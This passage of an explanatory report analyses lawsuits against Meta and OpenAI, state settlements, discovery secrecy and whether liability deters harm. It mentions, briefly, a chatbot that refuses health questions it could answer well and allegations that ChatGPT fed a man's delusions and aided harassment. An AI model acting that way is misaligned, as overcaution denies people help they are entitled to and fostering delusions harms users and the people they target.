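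Two jurors told reporters that the jury reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn, while considering what Kaley had been through and the work she could now do. That is a reasonable way to compensate someone but a strange way to punish a company, because her likely earnings have nothing to do with how much it would take to change Meta's behaviour. The punitive damages doubled her award, but the firm in the earlier $100 million example would have needed damages 25 times larger to face the whole loss.

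In June, Judge Kuhl refused the companies' requests for a new trial, as The News International's *Google, Meta appeal for youth social media addiction case denied* (2026) reports under a misleading headline. In July, Meta appealed (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), and then YouTube did too (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticised the ruling in Garcia's case, gives little weight to any of the trial results until appeals courts rule on Section 230 and the First Amendment.

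### The case Meta would not pay to end

The second bellwether plaintiff, a Florida boy identified as R.K.C., reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, but Meta refused to settle. On 22 July 2026, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta and got nothing from it, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026).

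| Company | Kaley G.M. | R.K.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Went to trial, lost $4.2 million | Refused to settle, paid nothing |
| Google | Went to trial, lost $1.8 million | Settled |
| TikTok | Settled | Settled |
| Snap | Settled | Settled |

Meta's behaviour towards R.K.C. closely fits the earlier settlement model, in which a company with many pending cases refuses to settle the weak ones. R.K.C.'s claim against Meta looks weak. Meta's lawyers said he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Goldman was still shocked that Meta preferred to face the cost of a trial alone "rather than write a small check".

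Kaley's case is harder to explain. Under the same model, Meta should have paid generously to avoid losing a strong case, as TikTok and Snap may have done. Meta and Google may have thought her claim was weak, given her childhood. Another explanation, from the technology litigator Jessica Nall, is that Meta wants appeals courts to rule on its Section 230 and free speech defences, and a settlement would not have produced a ruling.

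Such a ruling could save Meta far more than one verdict costs it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta expects 3,000 remaining claims to cost it $200,000 each, or $600 million in all, and sees a 20 per cent chance that an appeals court will throw them out. That chance is worth $120 million to Meta, almost 29 times what it lost to Kaley. But Meta could have settled with her and appealed a later defeat instead, so this can only be part of the explanation.

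The plaintiffs' lawyers were also choosing their cases carefully. Nall thinks they dismissed R.K.C.'s case to avoid a defence verdict, which could have lowered the value of the remaining claims. A firm with many other clients has more to lose from such a verdict than one boy who has already settled with three companies. Google may have changed its approach because Kaley's victory raised its estimate of the risk, or R.K.C. may simply have had a better case against YouTube than against Instagram.

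Goldman points out that settlements partly defeat the purpose of bellwether trials. Judge Kuhl planned these trials to cover a range of plaintiffs, but the first two produced only one verdict. She scheduled trials for three more plaintiffs to begin on 28 October.

### New Mexico's penalties and cleanup fund

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. As the state's chief legal officer, he can sue on behalf of the public. The case went to trial in two phases, which New Mexico's First Judicial District Court describes in detail in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

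In the first phase, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting how safe its platforms were. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each:

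75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

No teenager had to testify about a diagnosis, and the state did not have to prove that any of the 75,000 had fallen ill. The verdict came on 24 March, the day before Kaley's.

In the second phase, the judge decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Pollution is the typical example. Meta compared its platforms to a factory to argue that a court could make it stop the emissions but could not close the plant. In August, the judge accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta, treating the content as the factory's product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as pollution that had spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

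The way the state proved causation matters a great deal for the comparison with private suits. Its expert Zachary Ward estimated that 26 per cent of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. For the state, that is evidence of harm to thousands of people. For one depressed teenager, it implies a 74 per cent chance that the symptoms would have appeared anyway, which falls well short of "more likely than not". The teenager would need evidence about their own life, and the company's lawyers would search that life for other causes, as they did with Kaley's. (Meta's experts disputed that the studies show social media causes such harm at all. The judge found their approach too restrictive.)

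The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge cut it to five years and reduced the sum further because other companies shared the blame.

The judge was more cautious about the design of the apps. For five years, Meta has to keep teenagers' accounts private by default, stop recommending them to adults, and have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. It also has to try to build a model that detects users under 13. But Meta had proposed or already introduced many of these measures, and the judge refused to ban infinite scroll or autoplay. The judge reasoned that an order binding only one company could put it at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage and might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that changing features the whole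 industry uses was a job for legislators or regulators.

### The agreement with 47 states

The largest result was a settlement with Meta on 26 August 2026, in the second week of another trial. Twenty-nine states had sued the company together in federal court in October 2023, and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, and New Mexico already had its judgment. Florida rejected the offer, which its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called a "weak payoff attempt", and he promised a trial (Orlando Weekly).

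Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the day the parties submitted it, according to PPC Land (2026). Her signature made it a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like any other judgment. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The consent judgment guarantees the states $12.19 billion over ten years and could bring them as much as $17.1 billion. The states would get the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar limits on teenage use, including a one-hour daily limit, a block at night and age checks. The two companies would also have to pay a matching amount between them, as PBS reports. Fortune (2026) gives slightly higher figures from Meta's own announcement, about $12.7 billion guaranteed out of $18 billion, which apparently include Texas.

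Meta will pay about $1.2 billion a year if the guaranteed money arrives in equal instalments. The states' lawyers had signalled that they would seek roughly $200 billion at trial, according to Fortune, so the guaranteed total is 6 per cent of that. Meta would still have to lose about 2,900 cases like Kaley's to pay as much as that total.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the limits for users under 18:

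- two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no displayed counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised

The two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined. If the other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Full-screen interruptions also appear after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most state laws on teenage social media use at most ban night-time notifications and require voluntary time limits.

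The condition about YouTube and TikTok is a clever answer to the problem that stopped the New Mexico judge. A strict limit on one app may just send teenagers to another, so the strictest limits apply only if Meta's competitors accept them too. The condition also gives Meta mixed incentives. If its rivals refuse, Meta keeps about $4.9 billion and the looser limits, but must compete against apps with fewer restrictions.

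An independent auditor with access to company data, systems and staff will check whether Meta complies and report to a committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. Meta had six months to make the product changes, and most obligations last ten years. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* objects that the agreement relies on Meta's own definitions of critical terms and requires little detailed public disclosure. Those are serious weaknesses, because a teenager whom Meta's systems mistake for an adult will get none of the protections. But it welcomes the auditor, who will be the first examiner of Meta's product design not chosen by Meta.

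### What a state can do that a family cannot

| | Kaley G.M. | New Mexico | 47 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Negligent design | Deception, public nuisance | Deceptive and unfair practices, children's data |
| Result | Jury verdict, under appeal | Jury verdict and judge's order | Consent judgment |
| Meta's payment | $4.2 million | $942 million | $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Changes to the apps | None ordered | Five years | Mostly ten years |
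| Who gets the money | Kaley | The state and a fund for treatment and prevention | The states |

States also have powers that private plaintiffs lack. Most attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, while a family normally can't do so until its lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. An arbitration clause in a user's contract does not bind the state. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on children's data, lets states, but not parents, sue. Penalties for each violation, like New Mexico's, can also add up to a very large sum even when the harm is hard to prove in any single case.

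Public and private enforcement overlap more than the table shows. New Mexico hired Motley Rice, a private firm that specialises in suing large companies, to help with its case. The state's nuisance law also lets a private citizen sue in the state's name to end a nuisance, and makes a losing defendant pay the citizen's legal fees. A small organisation in New Mexico could therefore, in principle, have asked for some of the same court orders, but it would have had to pay for years of litigation before recovering any legal fees.

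The states that settled got less money per resident than New Mexico won in court. New Mexico's judgment is about $450 per resident, while California will receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or about $38 to $54 per resident. However, an appeal could reduce New Mexico's award, and the settling states got limits on daily use that the New Mexico court did not order.

Injured teenagers get no direct compensation from either public case. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the state's share, which the settlement earmarks for preventing or treating harm to young people. The settlement doesn't affect private claims, so families can still sue for their own losses. But they have no right to enforce its terms, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. If Meta breaks the two-hour limit and the attorneys general do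 nothing, a parent can't sue Meta for violating the agreement.

### Did private suits prepare the ground?

One reading is that private plaintiffs did the hard early work and the states collected the money. Private lawyers had brought together their California cases by October 2022, a year before the 29 states sued. The states' case then joined the private injury suits before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. By the time Meta settled with the states, a private plaintiff had won a jury verdict against it that included a finding of malice.

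The New Mexico judge's ruling contains better evidence for this reading. The judge had no binding decision on how Section 230 applies to the design of an app, and so relied on three cases from elsewhere. Two were private suits over deaths. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. The third was Nevada's suit against TikTok. The two private suits therefore helped New Mexico to overcome one of Meta's main defences.

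The states may also have reached their settlements without the private lawsuits. Several attorneys general announced a joint investigation of Meta in November 2021, before the states sued. The former employee Frances Haugen had already made internal research public, so the first damaging documents came from a whistleblower, not from private discovery. Much of the states' case was about deception, which does not depend on a theory of defective design.

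The timing also favours the states. State attorneys general and Meta say in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that they had negotiated for more than two years, so talks had begun by August 2024, at least 19 months before Kaley's verdict. The New Mexico trial ran at the same time as hers, and its jury finished a day earlier, so it could not have been responding to her verdict either. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the states' claims and found that, if the children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent.

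Meta's choices may be the best evidence. Five weeks before it agreed to pay the states at least $12 billion, it would not pay R.K.C. a small sum. The agreement with the states left every private case open, so Meta was not paying to end them. Meta may have learned from Kaley's verdict that juries could be hostile, and its talks with the states had evidently not produced a deal before then. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the verdict affected the settlement amount.

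Most of the money and nearly all of the changes to the apps resulted from the states' powers. Private suits contributed legal rulings, which matter more when a state's case depends on how the apps are designed. It is harder to judge how much private suits helped uncover Meta's documents, because the states could demand documents themselves.

Meta also changed some of its practices before any court ordered it to. The New Mexico judge found that it had made "significant improvements" to protections for adolescents during the litigation. But Meta faced private suits, state suits and new laws in those years, so the finding does not show which kind of plaintiff prompted the improvements.

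### The states turn to OpenAI

States have also begun suing OpenAI. Florida has filed a suit, and Bernard and Hendrix counted complaints from eight state attorneys general in one week of October 2026. California sued on 16 November. According to a Los Angeles Times report that month, it alleges that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards.

Claims that OpenAI misled families about ChatGPT's safety, designed it to keep children talking, or collected young children's data would follow the Meta cases most closely. If a state could show that 10,000 teenagers used ChatGPT because nobody had properly informed them of its risks, the penalty at New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 per violation would be $50 million. The state would not have to prove that ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

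The New Mexico ruling already covers chatbots, requiring Meta to prevent its AI characters from having romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18. Meta expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as instructed, but it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. The judge was unimpressed and called harmful use of a chatbot "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". That reasoning does not bind courts in other states, but it directly counters OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

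California's claim over Hugging Face resembles the Meta cases much less. It shares the idea that a company should have foreseen the harm from its own design choices. But no customer was involved in the break-in, so there were no misled parents or teenage users to count toward a penalty for each deceived user, like the one that produced $375 million in New Mexico.

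## What lawsuits reveal about AI companies, and what stays secret

Discovery can hurt a company even if it never loses a case, because the documents one family obtains can reach investors, customers and other victims.

The formula for expected liability gives a rough idea of the effect. In the first example, a developer expected to pay only $4 million for $100 million of harm. Suppose one family's suit brings out an internal warning. News coverage doubles the share of victims who sue, from one in ten to one in five, and the warning raises their chance of recovering from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who recover still get 80 per cent of their loss, so the developer now expects to pay

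$100 million × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = $11.2 million,

even if the first family got very little. The $10 million safeguard would now save it half of that, or $5.6 million. That is too little on its own. But if the developer also expected the scandal to cost it $8.8 million in lost business, and the safeguard halved that cost too, it would break even by installing the safeguard.

### Finding out what a company knew

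In *When All Else Fails* (2006, final version 2007), University of Texas law professor Wendy Wagner argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only thing that works when a manufacturer conceals what outsiders need to know about its product. This contradicts the common view that regulators are better than courts at making risky products safe. A regulator often has to rely on what the manufacturer submits, and its staff earn nothing extra for investigating further. A contingency-fee lawyer gets paid for finding what the company hid, and can question its engineers under oath.

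Car recalls and drug labelling provide some support for this. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private litigators' investigations directly helped to start car recalls. *The Omniscient Agency Myth*, a defence of tort suits by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, points out that changes to American drug labels often come several years after the evidence. Wagner's argument also applies to AI developers that are hiding nothing, because most of the people who understand a new model's risks work for the company that built it.

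The public usually first hears of wrongdoing from sources other than lawsuits, though. In *Reputation Through Litigation* (2016), the legal scholar Roy Shapira cites an estimate that filing a suit broke the news in only 73 of 1,099 cases of financial misconduct. Shapira thinks litigation matters more as a "second opinion", because people quickly learn what happened but can't tell whether it was an accident or a sign of how the company works.

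In 1996, juice from the American company Odwalla made several young children ill. Odwalla had a wholesome image, and customers believed its managers when they said they could not have foreseen the contamination. Then the families' lawyers obtained internal documents showing that the managers had known of the danger and ignored warnings, and the company's reputation fell sharply. Litigation, by contrast, produced evidence in Audi's favor after a 1986 television report claimed that its cars accelerated by themselves. The report's main interviewee admitted under cross-examination that she had told the police she mistook the accelerator for the brake. Audi later ran newspaper advertisements quoting the official investigation that cleared it.

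The Audi case also matters for deterrence, because a company has more reason to be careful if a court can later tell that it was careful. But Shapira warns that people tend to overreact to vivid failures at famous companies and underreact to obscure, complicated ones. A chatbot's cruel message to a teenager will probably damage a developer's reputation more than a skipped security test, even if the test mattered more.

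### The tobacco documents

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for more than four decades the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. It took 44 years for the litigation to produce one of the best-known disclosures in American legal history.

The first big disclosure of the tobacco industry's secrets came from a leak. Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, sued a paralegal it accused of stealing confidential documents, some of which had reached members of Congress. The Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesperson on public health, later wrote that these documents showed the manufacturers had known for decades that tobacco was addictive and caused cancer, and had concealed the evidence. The Food and Drug Administration also obtained industry documents on how the companies controlled nicotine levels, so regulators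 were less helpless than Wagner's argument might suggest.

In 1994, the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the major tobacco companies. Their 1998 settlement required the companies to put millions of pages of internal documents in two depositories, one in Minnesota and the other in Guildford, England. A larger settlement with 46 states later that year required the companies to put documents online and add more until 2010, as *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* describes. Litigation has released more than 47 million pages, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*.

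Researchers are still working through the tobacco industry's internal documents. Much of the evidence on the toxicity of second-hand smoke comes from studies the industry never meant to publish (*A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program*). Lee and Collin used the Guildford files to trace cigarette smuggling into China, and found that a quarter of one company's profits came from what its staff called "transit" trade (*The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*).

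The documents also helped later plaintiffs. In 2002, a Los Angeles jury ordered Philip Morris to pay one smoker, Betty Bullock, $28 billion in punitive damages. The jurors reasoned that only one in 28,000 Californians made ill by tobacco sues, so they multiplied a typical $1 million award by 28,000. This is the same correction as the multiple of 25 in the first example, and it met the same legal obstacle. The judge cut the award to $28 million, and a second jury later awarded $13.8 million.

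The archive is incomplete. The companies still withhold some documents as privileged or as trade secrets (*Tobacco Company Efforts*), and they had a history of destroying others. Japan Tobacco did not sign the settlement, so outsiders know much less about that company.

Individual smokers sued tobacco companies for forty years, but a state and a big insurer negotiated the publication of the companies' internal documents. A family suing OpenAI could ask for the same term, but the company would probably offer it money to drop the request, as in the earlier example of the family paid for its silence.

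### How evidence stays hidden

Much of what a company hands over in discovery never becomes public. A judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the documents, usually to the lawyers and their experts. Documents filed in court are presumed to be open to the public, but the judge can seal them. Protecting trade secrets is a common reason for both protective orders and sealing. Attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide a safety test simply by emailing the results to its lawyers.

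In 1991, the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller observed that nobody had data on whether court secrecy hid dangers from the public. To gather such data, Reuters used software to search the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits from 2006 to 2016, two of its reporters told Congress (Levine and Girion, 2019, *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*). It found that judges had let the parties seal material in at least 65 per cent of the product liability cases.

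The reporters then read the court records of the 115 largest groups of product cases from the previous twenty years, which comprised nearly 250,000 individual suits. In 55 of the 115 groups, they found sealed information relevant to public health and safety. In 85 per cent of those 55, the judge had given no reason for the secrecy. In 45 of the 55, the protective order let the parties mark almost any document confidential (Reuters, 2019). Plaintiffs' lawyers challenged the secrecy in 23, and judges nearly always refused to unseal the evidence. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) notes that these figures leave out thousands of cases in state courts.

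In nearly all of the 55 groups, the plaintiffs' own lawyers filed the material under seal. A dispute over secrecy delays the client's money and the lawyer's fee, and most of the benefit of winning it goes to people outside the case. Suits over General Motors cars whose roofs collapsed in rollovers show how much effort it can take to make evidence public. In 2004, a Los Angeles lawyer persuaded a judge to release the company's test results, at a cost of about $100,000 in staff time. Paula Lawlor, a researcher on the case, then used $70,000 from her own injury settlement to campaign for stronger roofs and hand-delivered more than 1,000 pages to the federal car safety regulator. The regulator doubled the required roof strength in 2009 and expected the change to prevent 135 deaths a year.

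It had already been considering a stronger standard before Lawlor arrived, so no one can say how much the documents added. Reuters also claims that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured after judges sealed evidence about the products, but it's unclear how many of them disclosure would have protected, since some would have used the products anyway. Defendants also have real interests in secrecy. Al Cortese, a lobbyist who spent years defending court secrecy, told Reuters that companies need secrecy orders to contain costs and guard trade secrets, and that their files are private even in a public court.

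Still, judges who give no reasons do not show that they weighed those interests. Protective orders can also be narrower. In one suit over talcum powder, the plaintiffs' lawyer Eric Holland negotiated an order that let Johnson & Johnson mark only information such as trade secrets and personal details as confidential. Internal documents about asbestos in the powder became public, and scientists used them in a presentation to the Food and Drug Administration. The families suing over ChatGPT will have the most influence over secrecy early on, when their lawyers negotiate the protective order but have little idea what the documents contain.

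### What the AI cases have brought out

The biggest discovery dispute so far is over users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted them as evidence that the chatbot reproduces Times articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September. In November, she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

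OpenAI's privacy objection was reasonable, since the users were not parties to the lawsuit. The alternative it proposed would also have given the company more control over what the Times saw. The order gave the conversations to the newspaper's legal team and not to the public.

In injury cases, the relevant conversations usually belong to one person, and judges have ordered their release more quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Four days later, a San Francisco judge told the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by the end of that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order came quickly because she had asked for emergency protection, and most plaintiffs will wait far longer.

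Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada have produced the most important ruling on public access. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police, and she had opened another. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 suits in federal court in California by families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. The plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees had considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them, and that it had no legal duty to warn anyone.

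OpenAI also asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute on stored communications. On 3 December, Corley rejected all three arguments and ordered the release of most of the logs five days later. She noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She kept advice on making weapons and explosives sealed, which seems plainly right.

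Corley also called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. As with tobacco, leaks made it harder to justify secrecy in court. OpenAI has since promised better detection of banned users who return and procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Public anger over the shooting may have prompted those promises as much as the lawsuits did.

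Chat logs show what a model did, but not what its developer knew. The most informative material on what developers knew has come from Elon Musk's failed suit against OpenAI, in which the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The injury suits have so far produced mostly allegations. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that GPT-4o would launch a day before a Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The family made similar claims before discovery could have given them any documents, and no jury has tested the allegations.

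### When the developer asks the questions

AI companies can also use discovery to demand evidence from their critics, and it costs a small organisation far more, relative to its means, than it costs OpenAI. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small organisation that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That could justify asking about Musk's money, but it is a weak reason to ask for messages about a state law.

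OpenAI also asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service, along with photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. OpenAI disputes causation, so it has a legitimate reason to look for witnesses. But another family that reads about such a request may decide not to sue, even if a judge would have refused the request.

Judges refuse some requests for records. In November 2024, a judge denied OpenAI's request for records of how The New York Times used AI tools, which OpenAI had argued were relevant to fair use.

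### Does liability discourage safety research?

If lawyers can use a company's own warnings against it, the company has a reason not to write them. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious flaws in relying on tort law for AI. A test that finds a danger may help victims prove what injured them, but it also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

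Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a study of whether its new model has a certain flaw, and there is a one in four chance that it does. As in the first example, the flaw would mean $100 million of harm and $4 million of expected liability, and a $10 million safeguard would halve both. Without the study, the developer expects to pay 0.25 × $4 million = $1 million. If it does the study and finds the flaw, it can install the safeguard and still expect $2 million of liability, for a total of $12 million. If ignoring a written warning would cost at least as much, doing the study brings the developer's total expected cost to $1 million + 0.25 × $12 million = $4 million.

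| | No study | Study, and safeguard if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | $25 million | $16 million |
| Expected cost to the developer | $1 million | $4 million |

The developer saves $3 million by not looking, and society loses $9 million.

A developer that always paid for all the harm it caused would study its product's risks, because its costs would be the same as society's. But one reason developers don't always pay is that they haven't done the study, which might have been the victims' best evidence. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* made this problem well known in 1997. The Center for Progressive Reform argues instead that liability gives manufacturers a continuous incentive to watch for risks. Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger depends on how likely victims are to prove their case without evidence from the company.

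Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would still have to prove what caused their injury, so evidence of causation would be even more damaging to the company. A developer might also prefer to release a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, because it would then have no logs connecting the model to a crime.

Wagner (2024) writes in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling research on their products, especially in biomedicine. Two frontier developers have shown signs of similar habits. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that privilege did not protect the advice. Meta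 said the discussions were routine and that it had destroyed no findings. In 2024, the judge in the US government's search monopoly case criticised Google for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. Its internal chats had disappeared after 24 hours by default.

Neither example involves a test of an AI model, and some evidence points the other way. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It released the figure with results showing that its newest model handled such conversations better, so it had something to gain from publishing. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI also cites its mental health testing as proof that it took care, so a record of testing can help a defendant if the results are good.

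Monitoring creates the same dilemma as testing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the fact that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter and its staff reviewed her account. The Raines rely on 377 flagged messages. Both cases would be harder to prove if OpenAI had not monitored its users. A company could respond by acting on what it finds, or by monitoring less. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if it monitored less, because checks that were never run leave no records to obtain in discovery.

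### Protecting safety research, or requiring it

Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't prove negligence by showing that a company fixed its product after an accident. The rule doesn't cover a warning that someone wrote before the accident, which is the document a developer worries about.

Legislators could extend the protection. Since 2005, a federal law has let hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations without those analyses becoming evidence in malpractice suits, though the patient's medical records stay available. An AI version might protect the incident analyses that developers share with each other or with a government body, and leave chat logs and original test results open to discovery. That would encourage developers to learn from one another's accidents. It would do less for the study in the example, because plaintiffs could still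 obtain its results. Protecting the results too would withhold the evidence that Wagner wants lawsuits to uncover.

Ramakrishnan instead suggests that a developer that loses a case should pay an extra penalty if it did not make reasonable efforts to find and disclose the harm, or did not employ independent investigators. To make the study worthwhile in the example, the penalty would have to add $12 million, three times the developer's ordinary liability, to what it expected to pay for the flaw. Ramakrishnan also proposes making directors personally liable after a catastrophe, but doubts that any of these changes would be enough.

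Ramakrishnan prefers to require developers by law to investigate their risks, and to empower government officials or independent experts to check that they do it properly. This has a clear advantage over protected reporting, because the developer can no longer save money by not looking and victims can still use what it finds. But someone has to decide which tests to require for dangers that nobody understands well yet, and a developer that only has to pass those tests may not look any further.

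The checkers also need to be independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing groups, and may still own shares in the companies they examine. The groups also need the developers' permission to test their models. A legal right of access would remove that need, and might make it easier for injured families to find experts willing to testify against a developer.

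## Does the threat of liability change what companies do?

The formula for expected liability predicts that companies take more care when they expect to pay more for harm. Nobody has yet tested this on AI developers. Most of the research concerns American doctors, because states have often changed the rules for suing them, which lets researchers compare patients in those states with patients elsewhere.

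### Hospitals after damage caps

The most common change states make to malpractice law is a cap on damages for pain and suffering. If the fear of paying damages makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that it did. They studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, which Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, lists as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. Preventable injuries in hospitals became more common there than in comparison states. Deaths did not measurably rise, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*

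Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that caps on malpractice damages had almost no effect on the quality of care. They used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Their measures included deaths from heart attacks and strokes, cancer screening, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect on deaths. At one end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, deaths were only 2 per cent lower where there was no cap.

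But Frakes and Jena got a different result when they studied changes in what the law expects of doctors. Some states stopped judging doctors by local customs and adopted a national standard. Quality rose substantially where the new standard demanded better care, and it did not fall where the standard demanded less.

Their explanation is that malpractice law mostly lets doctors set their own standard, because courts judge them by what doctors customarily do. A doctor who follows the custom is safe from liability, at least if the court identifies the custom correctly. A cap on damages therefore changes little, whereas a higher standard requires doctors to do something new.

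The wider literature is closer to Frakes and Jena on caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps generally do not worsen patients' outcomes. (The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in caps, funded the review.)

Even a sensible doctor might ignore a cap on damages, because expected liability is already so low. At the claim rate from the New York hospital study, the expected payment in the earlier example was about 0.6 per cent of the harm, or $6,100 for a careless mistake that does a patient $1 million of harm. A cap that reduces awards by a quarter lowers that by about $1,500, and most doctors have insurance anyway, so it probably wouldn't change how they practise. The finding that caps do little is therefore weak evidence about what a large increase in liability would do.

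The American military provides a more drastic test, because active-duty patients treated on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Courtemanche and Garuccio report two studies of this by Michael Frakes and the economist Jonathan Gruber. Doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for patients who could not sue and spent less on their hospital care. But a comparison of births found no sign that the lack of liability led to worse outcomes. Liability clearly changed what doctors did, but whether it made patients safer is much less clear. Similarly, an AI developer that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse health questions it could have answered well.

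### Accidental deaths

Two groups of economists looked beyond hospitals and studied accidental deaths from causes such as falls, drowning and fire, leaving out car accidents. Both compared states before and after they limited liability, but they disagree about which reforms matter.

| | Carvell and colleagues | Rubin and Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Years studied | 1981–2004 | 1981–2000 |
| Limits on collecting everything from one defendant | 2.8 per cent fewer deaths | No clear effect |
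| Caps on pain and suffering | No clear effect | 3.5 per cent fewer deaths |
| Deducting insurance payouts from damages | More deaths | 4.7 per cent more deaths |
| Drug overdoses | Analysed separately | Included |
| Separate time trend for each state | Yes | Only as a check |

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimated that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that potential victims took more care when they could expect less compensation. If they are right, liability can increase deaths when it falls on people who sell products and services that make others safer.

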